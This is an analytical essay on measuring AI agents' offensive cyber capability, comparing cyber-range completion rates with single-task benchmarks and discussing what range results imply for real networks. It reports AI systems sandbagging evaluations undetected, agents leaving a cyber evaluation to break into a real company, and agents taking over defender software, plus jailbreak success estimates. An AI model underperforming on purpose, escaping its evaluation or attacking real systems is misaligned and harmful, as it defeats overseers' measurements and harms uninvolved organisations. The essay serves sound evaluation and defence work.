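Suppose a range has 32 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability r, and a run ends at the first failure. The completion rate is then r³². A model that is 95% reliable at each step finishes 19% of its runs, and a model that is 98% reliable finishes 52%.

The same improvement would be hard to detect on a benchmark of 95 single tasks, where the two models would solve about 90 and 93. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 percentage points, so the result would be statistically significant in only about one test in five. Detecting the three-point difference with 80% power would take about 590 tasks. On the range, 32 runs per model would be enough, but a test with the usual ten would miss the difference more than half the time.

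The improvement looks small on the benchmark, where the score rose from 95% to 98%, but the failure rate fell by more than half, from 5% to 2%. An evaluator who saw a nearly flat benchmark score and a steep rise on the range might conclude that the model had learned to plan, when it had only become more reliable at individual steps.

The invented figures are close to what AISI observed on The Last Ones. If every step were equally reliable, the average number of completed steps would be:

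average steps = r(1 − r³²) ÷ (1 − r)

Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a reliability of 95.3% per step, and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's average of 22 corresponds to 97.6%. A gain of just over two percentage points per step could account for the whole difference between the averages.

The same calculation predicts completion rates of 22% and 46%, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs and Mythos Preview finished three. Chance could explain the shortfall, or the later steps may be harder than the earlier ones. AISI's paper on its first two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, supports the idea that later steps are harder. The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps, and AISI equated this with about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need. If those were the first 22 steps, they take an expert about 16 minutes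 each on average, and the last ten take about 48 minutes each.

### Retries and unequal steps

Real agents can often retry a failed step. If an agent notices every failure and gets one independent retry per step, 95% reliability per step becomes 99.75%, and the completion rate rises from 19% to 92.3%. For the model that starts at 98%, the completion rate rises from 52% to 98.7%. Retries shrink the gap between the two models from 33 points to about 6.

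Retries also allow models to differ in a way that single tasks can't measure. An agent may copy a password wrongly at step 5 and discover the mistake only at step 12, when the login fails. Suppose two models are both 95% reliable at each step of a 32-step range, but one of them later finds and repairs half its mistakes. Its effective reliability is 97.5%, so it finishes 44% of its runs, while the other finishes 19%. Both would score 95% on single tasks, because each task ends before the mistake could show up. The ability to repair mistakes would be a real gain in autonomy. Choosing targets better, or keeping better notes on what the agent has already learned, could have a similar effect.

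Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose 30 of the 32 steps always succeed and the other two succeed 20% of the time. The average reliability is still 95%, but the completion rate is only 4%. If a new model succeeds at the two hard steps 68% of the time, the average rises to 98% and the completion rate to 46%. A broad benchmark would again show a gain of about three points, but a set of tasks resembling the two hard steps would show a gain of 48 points. Before attributing a range gain to autonomy, evaluators should therefore test both models on tasks that match the step where the older model stopped.

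Finally, steps in the same run may succeed or fail together. An agent might be 99% reliable at each step when it starts with a good plan and 91% reliable when it starts with a bad one. If half its runs start with each kind of plan, its average reliability is still 95%, but it finishes 39% of its runs instead of 19%. Average reliability on separate tasks therefore predicts completion rates poorly, even when evaluators measure it exactly.

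### Saturated benchmarks

When both models score near the maximum on single tasks, range gains will almost inevitably exceed single-task gains if the newer model is better at anything. By 2026, models were scoring this high on many benchmarks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and considered them useless by late 2025. This is the company's account of its own agents, but AISI had similar trouble with its private tasks.

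AISI estimates time horizons from these narrow tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 80% reliability was 16 minutes. The method works only if the model fails enough of the longer tasks to show where its success rate drops to 80%.

But Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and AISI reports that it also solved the sixth every time once the token limit was removed. The data therefore provide almost no upper bound on either model's time horizon.

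The two models could also differ considerably on similar long tasks and still have the same perfect score. If a model either always or never solves a given task, solving six out of six is compatible with failing on up to 46% of such tasks.

AISI says it doesn't estimate time horizons from ranges because its narrow suite has many tasks with human completion times, while in May it had only two ranges. A time horizon comes from a curve of success rate against task length, and a single range provides only one point on that curve. Suppose a model finishes a 20-hour range in 60% of runs. Its odds of success are 1.5 to 1, and an 80% success rate requires odds of 4 to 1. If doubling a task's length halves the odds, the model's 80% horizon is 7.5 hours, but if doubling the length cuts the odds to a quarter, the horizon is about 12 hours. Both estimates assume that the 20-hour figure is correct, and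 AISI's own paper gave 14 hours for the same range.

The trend in time horizons is evidence about whether range gains exceed single-task gains, because it shows that single-task performance was improving fast. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, in the same spring that they became the first models to finish The Last Ones.

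To check for saturation, evaluators can look at the hardest tasks separately, add harder ones, or lower the token limit until models fail again. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens partly so that models still fail some tasks. If the newer model scores higher than the older one once the tasks are hard enough, the original scores were flat because the benchmark was too easy to separate the two models.

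### Budgets, scaffolds and training data

Range gains can also exceed single-task gains because the token budgets differ. AISI allows up to 40 times as many tokens on a range as on a narrow task, and finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger limits. A new model that uses long runs well could therefore improve a lot on ranges while the smaller limit holds back its single-task score.

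Running both tests at several token budgets would show whether range gains still exceed single-task gains. AISI's paper on its ranges provides only the range half of this comparison. With a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Larger budgets can't explain that gain, but without single-task scores at the same budget, we can't tell whether single-task performance rose less.

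A new scaffold can improve long runs without affecting short ones. For example, better compaction of the history helps an agent retain a password it found hours ago, but has no effect on a task that ends before the history fills up. Running the older model in the new scaffold would show how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

Training data can distort scores on both single tasks and ranges. If the single tasks or their solutions are public, the older model may already have an inflated score, which leaves less room for a gain. AISI has published a description of its range The Last Ones, so models trained since then may know the outline of the attack. Evaluators can rule out both problems by using private tasks and ranges built after both models finished training. Irregular keeps its scenarios private, but a fair comparison would also need single tasks that the models are equally unlikely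 to have seen.

### Testing one gain against another

Even without any of these problems, chance can make two similar gains look very different. Suppose that between two models, the score on a 95-task benchmark rises from 92% to 94%, while finished runs on a range rise from 2 of 10 to 7 of 10. Dividing each gain by its standard error gives a z-score of 0.5 for the benchmark and 2.1 for the range. A z-score above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, so only the range gain is significant.

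It is tempting to conclude that the model improved more on the range. But that is a claim about the difference between the two gains, and neither z-score tests it. To test it, an evaluator needs both gains on the same scale, such as log-odds:

gain = ln(new successes ÷ new failures) − ln(old successes ÷ old failures)

standard error = √(1 ÷ new successes + 1 ÷ new failures + 1 ÷ old successes + 1 ÷ old failures)

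The benchmark gain is 0.31 (standard error 0.57) and the range gain is 2.23 (standard error 1.05). The difference is 1.92, with a standard error of √(0.57² + 1.05²) = 1.20. The z-score is therefore 1.6 and the p-value is 0.11, so the data don't establish that the range gain was larger. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 4.3.

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this mistake in 2006 in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Its abstract, quoted in *The significance of significance testing* (2012), says the problem is not limited to results on either side of an arbitrary threshold. Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2 (z-score 1.28), which almost everyone would ignore, with one of 0.005 (z-score 2.81), which most people consider strong evidence. If the two results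 come from identical experiments, the difference between them has a z-score of 1.53 ÷ √2, or about 1.1.

The answer also depends on how the evaluator measures a gain.

| Scale | Benchmark gain | Range gain | z-score of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2 points | 50 points | 2.5 |
| Log-odds | 0.31 | 2.23 | 1.6 |
| Failures per step | 1.3 times rarer | 4.5 times rarer | 1.4 |

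On the percentage scale, the range gain is significantly larger, but the benchmark started at 92% and could gain at most 8 points. The last row adjusts for compounding by treating the range as a chain of equally reliable steps and each benchmark task as a single step, then comparing how much rarer step failures became. This scale suits the claim about autonomy best because it doesn't count the effect of a longer chain as an extra gain. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results, since in this example whether the difference is significant depends on the scale.

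The z-scores also somewhat overstate the evidence from the range, because they rely on an approximation that works poorly with ten runs. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.07 for 2 of 10 runs finished against 7 of 10, so even the range gain is doubtful. If the example's rates were the true ones, an evaluator would need nearly 80 range runs per model for an 80% chance of showing that the range gain exceeds the single-task gain on the log-odds scale.

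### Five comparisons

| Models compared | Single tasks | Ranges or scenarios | Does the pattern fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex | About the same | No clear gain | No |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview | Level on easy tasks, higher on expert ones | Higher | No |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Higher, with every task solved | Higher | No |
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | About the same | Opus 4.6 higher | Yes, but the evidence is weak |
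| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Higher in two of three groups | Higher | Only for evasion tasks |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports flat single-task scores, which could be half of the evidence that range performance improved more than single-task performance. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level CTFs. On CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of weaknesses in real web applications, it scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each. Treating those 102 runs as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −6 to 12 points, and the interval for web applications in general would be wider.

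OpenAI's CTF score could also hide a real gain, because it counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts has a 93% chance of at least one success in 12, and one that solves it in 40% has a 99.8% chance, so doubling the per-attempt success rate adds only 7 points. The same improvement would matter much more on a range, where an agent has to get through many steps in one run.

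GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, including its own cyber range. This doesn't establish a range gain either. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which the company measures with CVE-Bench. OpenAI had also added scenarios to the range, so the new scores aren't comparable with those in earlier system cards.

An outside test found little improvement of any kind. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex finished none of its multi-stage scenarios and was "materially similar" overall to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, with web search, and the older ones in its own agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the models. Any help the different set-up gave GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't enough for it to finish a scenario.

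**Claude Mythos Preview.** Mythos Preview got further on The Last Ones than any earlier model, but it performed about as well as the best of them on AISI's two easier levels of narrow tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives success rates of roughly 95% for the easiest level and 85% for the next. Judged by these two levels alone, the model's range gains would seem to exceed its single-task gains.

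The divergence disappears on the expert tasks, where Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 finished 0 of 10. If we add half a success and half a failure to each range count, to avoid dividing by zero, and treat AISI's published margins as standard errors, the difference between the two gains has a z-score of 0.9. These results provide almost no evidence that the range gain was larger than the expert-task gain.

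Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen other cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. This makes it more likely that better single-task skills contributed to the model's success on the range.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.5 solved all the atomic tasks and completed more scenarios than GPT-5.4. Because GPT-5.5 had the maximum score on the atomic tasks, a later model could improve only on the scenarios. However, Irregular reports that GPT-5.5 had stronger overall results than GPT-5.4 on both suites.

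"Solved" probably means solved at least once here, which makes a perfect score easy to reach. In a later test, the stronger GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 atomic challenges at least once but averaged only 52% on the evasion tasks. Irregular may have made the suite harder between the two tests. Even so, GPT-5.5's average success rates would have been more informative than a statement that it had solved everything.

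The comparison between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 is the closest match to the claim. AISI found that the two models performed about equally well at all four levels of narrow tasks. On the range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. So Opus 4.6 did better on the range despite similar results on narrow tasks.

Different token budgets probably don't explain this, because AISI found the same match on narrow tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI also saw broadly the same pattern on its other ranges.

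The single-task match is imprecise because 43 of the 70 tasks in the main comparison belong to the two easier levels, where the best models already score highly, and only eight are expert tasks. Opus 4.6 could be a few points more reliable without the comparison showing it, and over 32 steps that gap could produce the whole difference on the range. The lack of special tuning for GLM-5.2 might also matter more on long runs. The result is therefore only suggestive evidence of a difference in autonomy.

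**GPT-6 Astra.** Irregular's evasion tasks are the only group in these comparisons where the average stayed flat (51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra) and saturation can't explain it, since scores near 50% leave plenty of room to rise.

But the other single tasks did improve. The average on vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% to 100%, which may be enough to explain the scenario gain. If a scenario had ten equally hard steps, the two models' scenario averages of 27% and 59% would correspond to success rates of 88% and 95% per step. The evasion scores are also imprecise, because all three groups together have only 22 challenges. If the groups are about equal in size, evasion has about seven, and the true change on tasks of this kind could easily be 20 points in either direction.

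The measured range gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra depends heavily on which range an evaluator chooses. In July, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. A comparison there might have shown only a modest gain for GPT-6 Astra, because there was less room to improve on GPT-5.6 Sol's result. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. Ranges can hide or exaggerate a gain just as single-task benchmarks can, so evidence that range gains exceed single-task gains is more convincing if it appears on several ranges of different difficulty.

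### Separating security skill from long-range planning

AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones because it lacked security skill or because it lacked long-range planning. Testing the step where it stalled, first alone and then as part of the chain, would help separate these explanations.

Evaluators could run the experiment with the fewest resources by starting new runs just before the step where the model usually stalls. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on average up to step 11, so they would first check where its individual runs stopped. They would then restore the network to that point and give the agent everything it should have collected on the way. If GLM-5.2 passes the step in most runs, it probably has the necessary skill, and something about the long run held it back. If it still fails, the step is too hard for it.

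A full version would do this for all nine milestones of The Last Ones. Evaluators would measure how often the model gets from each milestone to the next when it starts fresh, and multiply the nine success rates:

predicted completion rate = s₁ × s₂ × … × s₉

They would then let the same model attempt the whole range. If it finishes about as often as predicted, its skill at the separate stages explains the result. If it finishes much less often, it performs worse on the stages during a long run than when it attempts them separately. It might finish more often than predicted if completing earlier stages helps with later ones.

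Comparing two models this way would show where a range gain came from. The table gives invented results for an older model and two possible successors.

| | Older model | Successor with better planning | Successor with better skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at each milestone alone | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Predicted completion rate | 39% | 39% | 63% |
| Observed completion rate | 10% | 40% | 16% |
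| Observed ÷ predicted | 0.26 | 1.03 | 0.25 |

Both successors finish more runs than the older model. The successor with better planning is only as skilled at each stage as the older model, but it no longer loses performance over a long run, as the claim about autonomy predicts. The successor with better skills still loses about as much performance as the older model did, and it finishes more often only because it is more reliable at each stage.

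The prediction needs many short runs because errors in the nine estimates compound. With ten runs per milestone and a true success rate of 90% at each, the 95% interval for the predicted completion rate is roughly 21% to 72%. With forty runs it narrows to about 28% to 53%. If each short run gets a ninth of the usual token budget, forty runs per milestone would use as many tokens as forty full runs and cost about $3,400 with Claude Opus 4.6. Adding forty full runs would double the cost.

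Two further versions of the full run could show what kind of planning is missing. In the first, the prompt would list the stages in order, so the agent would carry out the whole attack without having to find the route. If it did better, that would suggest the model has trouble choosing what to do next. In the second, a fresh copy of the agent would take over at each milestone with accurate notes. Improvement here would suggest errors in the model's memory or notes.

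A stage is somewhat easier when tested alone than in a full run, because the agent knows there is something to find nearby and starts from a clean network instead of one its own mistakes have altered. Evaluators can reduce this advantage by leaving the decoy machines in place and stating only the range's final objective, though they would then have to end each run when the agent reaches the next milestone. They could also start some runs from the network and notes the agent left in an earlier attempt. If the agent succeeds from the clean start but fails from its earlier network and notes, the damage happened before the step where it stalled.

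## What a range result says about real networks

A completion rate describes one network under one set of conditions. It applies to a real organisation only if that organisation resembles the range in the ways that matter to an attacker. The table compares AISI's best-known range and its hardest one with seven conditions of a real attack.

| Condition of a real attack | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
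|---|---|---|
| The attacker has to get in | Agent starts inside | Agent has no login, but a router error opened internal systems to it |
| Defenders respond | No defences | Automatic protection, nobody to respond |
| Being noticed has a cost | None | Protection may block an action, but the run continues |
| Cloud services hold accounts and data | None described | None |
| Employees use the network | None | None |
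| Software has recent security updates | Weaknesses planted on purpose | Updates from September 2026 onwards missing |
| The model has its public safeguards | Usually off | Off |

Neither range fully meets any of the seven. Most of the gaps make the ranges easier than a well-run company's network, though some could make them easier or harder.

### Getting in

Attackers can enter an organisation by exploiting a public-facing application, sending deceptive messages, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote service. These four routes accounted for 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. A range that starts the agent inside the network measures only the second part of this product:

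chance of takeover = chance of getting in × chance of takeover once inside

If an agent could get into 10% of companies and take over 90% of the networks it entered, it would succeed at 9% of companies. That would still be serious, because an attacker who can try many companies doesn't need a high chance of success at each one.

Attackers who use AI have broken into real systems. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. These included automated attempts to break into internet-facing systems, some of which succeeded and may have given attackers a foothold. But the NCSC describes a combination of human attackers, AI models and attack software, so these incidents don't show how often a model could get in alone.

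### Defenders and the cost of being noticed

In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy still has no incident response. On a real network, someone might respond to an alarm by disconnecting a machine or resetting a stolen password, and the agent would lose hours of work.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable but that detection helps only if defenders react in time, Diario TI reports. An agent's speed therefore matters much more on a defended network. Suppose, as an invented example, that a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would finish before the team stopped it about 45% of the time, compared with about 11% for one lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6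 Astra's median. Both models completed the range on every attempt, but against this team the faster one would succeed about four times as often. A faster agent might also set off more alarms, which this example ignores.

### Ranges with AI defenders

AI defenders are a cheaper way to fill part of this gap than a human security team. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 experiments in which an AI attacker and an AI defender worked on the same network at the same time. The experiments covered every combination of two networks (one for a simulated company and one for a simulated military organisation), five attacker profiles modelled on known state-linked groups, and two defender models. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6.

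The defender had a 30-minute head start to change passwords, tighten firewalls and review settings. It then watched alerts and network traffic, and could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services. The researchers counted an attack as a compromise if the agent gained control of the domain or spread to at least three machines, and as defended if the agent got no further than one machine.

All 10 attacks on the company network succeeded, taking over between 2 and 12 machines, while all 10 on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. This pattern held across attacker profiles and defenders, so the network seems to have mattered far more than who defended it.

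The military results may be weak evidence of how well the defenders performed. In the team's earlier work, an attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take over an undefended military-grade range, compared with 4 hours for a company one. If the new ranges were similar, the attacker's five and a half hours would probably have been too short even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating the same scans. Undefended runs of the same length would show whether the attackers could have succeeded without a defender, but every experiment included one.

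The earlier work did test attackers both with and without AI defenders, and adding the defenders reduced attackers' success rates by between 0% and 55%. Even with the largest reduction, an agent that always succeeded on an undefended range would still succeed 45% of the time. Nobody knows whether the 55% figure applies to models as strong as the Astra pair or to skilled human defenders.

Defences can also give an attacker something new to use. In 8 of the 10 attacks on the company network, the attacker took over the defender's software for managing machines and used it to control them. An added defence therefore may not lower an agent's chance of success.

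Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplied the agents and one of the defender models. Their paper, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, claims that static environments "severely underestimate real-world risk". But its own reduction of 0% to 55% suggests the opposite, because it means attackers do at least as well when nobody opposes them. An independent team should repeat these experiments before anyone relies on the numbers.

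These studies cover automated response better than AISI's ranges do, but they don't show how an agent would fare against an experienced security team. The wider literature has the same gap. Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) describes a review of 111 studies, mostly based on CTFs, laboratories and deliberately vulnerable applications. The reviewers want evaluators to record which alerts the agent triggers, how often it locks accounts or disrupts services, and how quickly defenders respond. Evaluators could add the first two measurements to an existing range without adding human defenders.

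### Cloud services, users and updates

AISI calls a network with no cloud services unusual. Most organisations have an outside provider manage at least some of their accounts, data or security tools. This could make an attack harder, because the provider may spot a suspicious login that a small company would miss. But it could also help the attacker, because one stolen administrator account may open many services at once. Zero Energy provides no evidence about which effect is larger.

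The absence of users also has mixed effects. An agent on Zero Energy has no users to deceive, but no users can report a computer behaving strangely. Help Net Security notes that Zero Energy also lacks the old systems and forgotten accounts that real networks accumulate. These can slow an agent's search, but they also give attackers more weaknesses to find.

Missing updates made Zero Energy easier to attack than a fully updated network if the agents' routes depended on flaws that software makers have since fixed. The range was more than two months behind on updates when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked it in mid-November. An organisation that follows the NCSC's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours would be better protected than the range in this respect, while one six months behind would be less protected. A real attacker could also read about the newly fixed flaws online, which the agents could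 not do.

### Safeguards on the public model

A criminal using a public model would have to get past safeguards that AISI switched off for its tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried twenty would have an 83% chance that at least one would work.

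In practice, the attacker's chance is probably lower. When one jailbreak fails, similar ones tend to fail too. OpenAI's classifiers also check what the model doesn't refuse, and the company applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. A long attack also requires the model to keep complying after the first request.

### Reasons a score may be too low

The same ranges can also understate what a model can do, because AISI fixes the budgets, uses a simple scaffold and gives the model no human help.

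A better scaffold can greatly improve a model's results. In the review of 111 studies, Singer and colleagues' scaffold, Incalmo, reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best rival system did so in 3. Newer models would probably gain less from a better scaffold.

A human expert could help an agent that is stuck or choose a better target for it, so a model that fails alone might still make a skilled attacker much faster. AISI did not measure this on Zero Energy, but the attacks the NCSC has seen since September combined people and models.

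A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI has found this only in tests that encouraged it, and it doesn't affect perfect scores on Zero Energy. But the possibility of deliberate failure weakens any claim that a model is safe because it failed a range.

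The Jakarta Post quotes AISI describing its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' abilities under the conditions of the test, but their completion rate could be lower on real networks. A model that always succeeds on Zero Energy might fail most of the time against a company with an alert security team.

### How AISI and the NCSC read the results

AISI's conclusions have been narrower than the headlines. After Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI said the model could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. After Zero Energy, AISI noted that real attackers still have to get into the network and then "avoid or outpace" any team watching it (quoted in Mathur).

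The National Cyber Security Centre published its own interpretation of the results the same day. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh argued that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation. He also said that the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine, and are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

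Haigh added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves. Organisations differ, so a result on a fairly secure network with no defenders is weak evidence about a bank with a security team on duty all night, but stronger evidence about a small company that has neither Zero Energy's controls nor anyone monitoring its network. The NCSC hasn't estimated how many organisations are like that small company, and AISI's test could not have measured this.

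In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion shows that AI agents can carry out a multi-step attack on a real organisation. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer called this and similar incidents a "serious reminder" of the risks. But the intrusion is a single success with no count of failures for comparison, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented it.

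### High and Critical

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs. The framework has two upper levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and placed GPT-5.6 Sol at that level too. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

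In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that it was. Most of the evidence in *Path to Astra* concerns the first condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a set of 20 recent flaws in a browser's script engine. On this set, Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

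OpenAI also cites expert-led assessments of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks, including one that escaped the browser's sandbox. The first condition rules out human intervention, so readers need to know how much the experts guided the model. Irregular's less impressive results, with no Elite challenge solved, are another reason to find out.

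*Path to Astra* cites no range result. AISI published the Zero Energy scores three months later, and they fit the second condition better than anything OpenAI cited. The agents had only an objective, with no planted route to it, and AISI saw them invent new methods. The fit is still uncertain because the condition refers to hardened targets in general, while Zero Energy is one network that the router error made easier to enter. OpenAI's wording also leaves open whether a network counts as hardened if nobody is defending it.

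Range results are more useful for showing that a model is Critical than for ruling it out. If a model takes over several hardened ranges by new methods, that is strong evidence that it meets the second condition. But a model that fails them all could still meet the first, since a range doesn't test whether it can find flaws in many real products. It may also have failed because it lacked enough tokens or a suitable scaffold.

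### Precaution or exaggeration

AISI's forecasting record is a good reason to act on range results before anyone has tested the models against real defenders. CursDeGuvernare reports that the institute raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and that models still improved faster than it predicted. If developers waited for proof on a fully defended network, they might not get it until the model was in use. OpenAI didn't wait for such proof and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. Caution also protects outsiders during testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until around the end of September after its agents acted against real people in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

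But precautions have drawbacks that a range doesn't measure. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or block some legitimate work at first, including work by people who defend networks. The NCSC's advice to organisations is easier to justify, because updating software and protecting administrator accounts would be worthwhile even if Zero Energy greatly overstated the danger. As Haigh acknowledged, none of that advice is new, so the range result only makes it more urgent.

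Sceptics reply that undefended simulations exaggerate the danger because they test something most attackers don't need. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most CTFs because criminals want easy money. Criminals still do well with flaws that are years old, and in September he had seen no rise in the use of unknown flaws. On this view, few attackers need a model that can do original research on a hardened network.

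The attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn partly support Sanabria's view. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. But the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before, and an autonomous agent offers the same advantages. Sanabria himself expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out an entire attack. An agent that can cross a hardened network for $168 can presumably cross a neglected one for less.

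AISI's ranges can't show how a model would do against a capable security team, as sceptics rightly say, and citing Zero Energy as proof of how it would do is overreaching. The case for precaution is stronger for organisations without such a team, because the largest difference between the range and a real network is much smaller for them.
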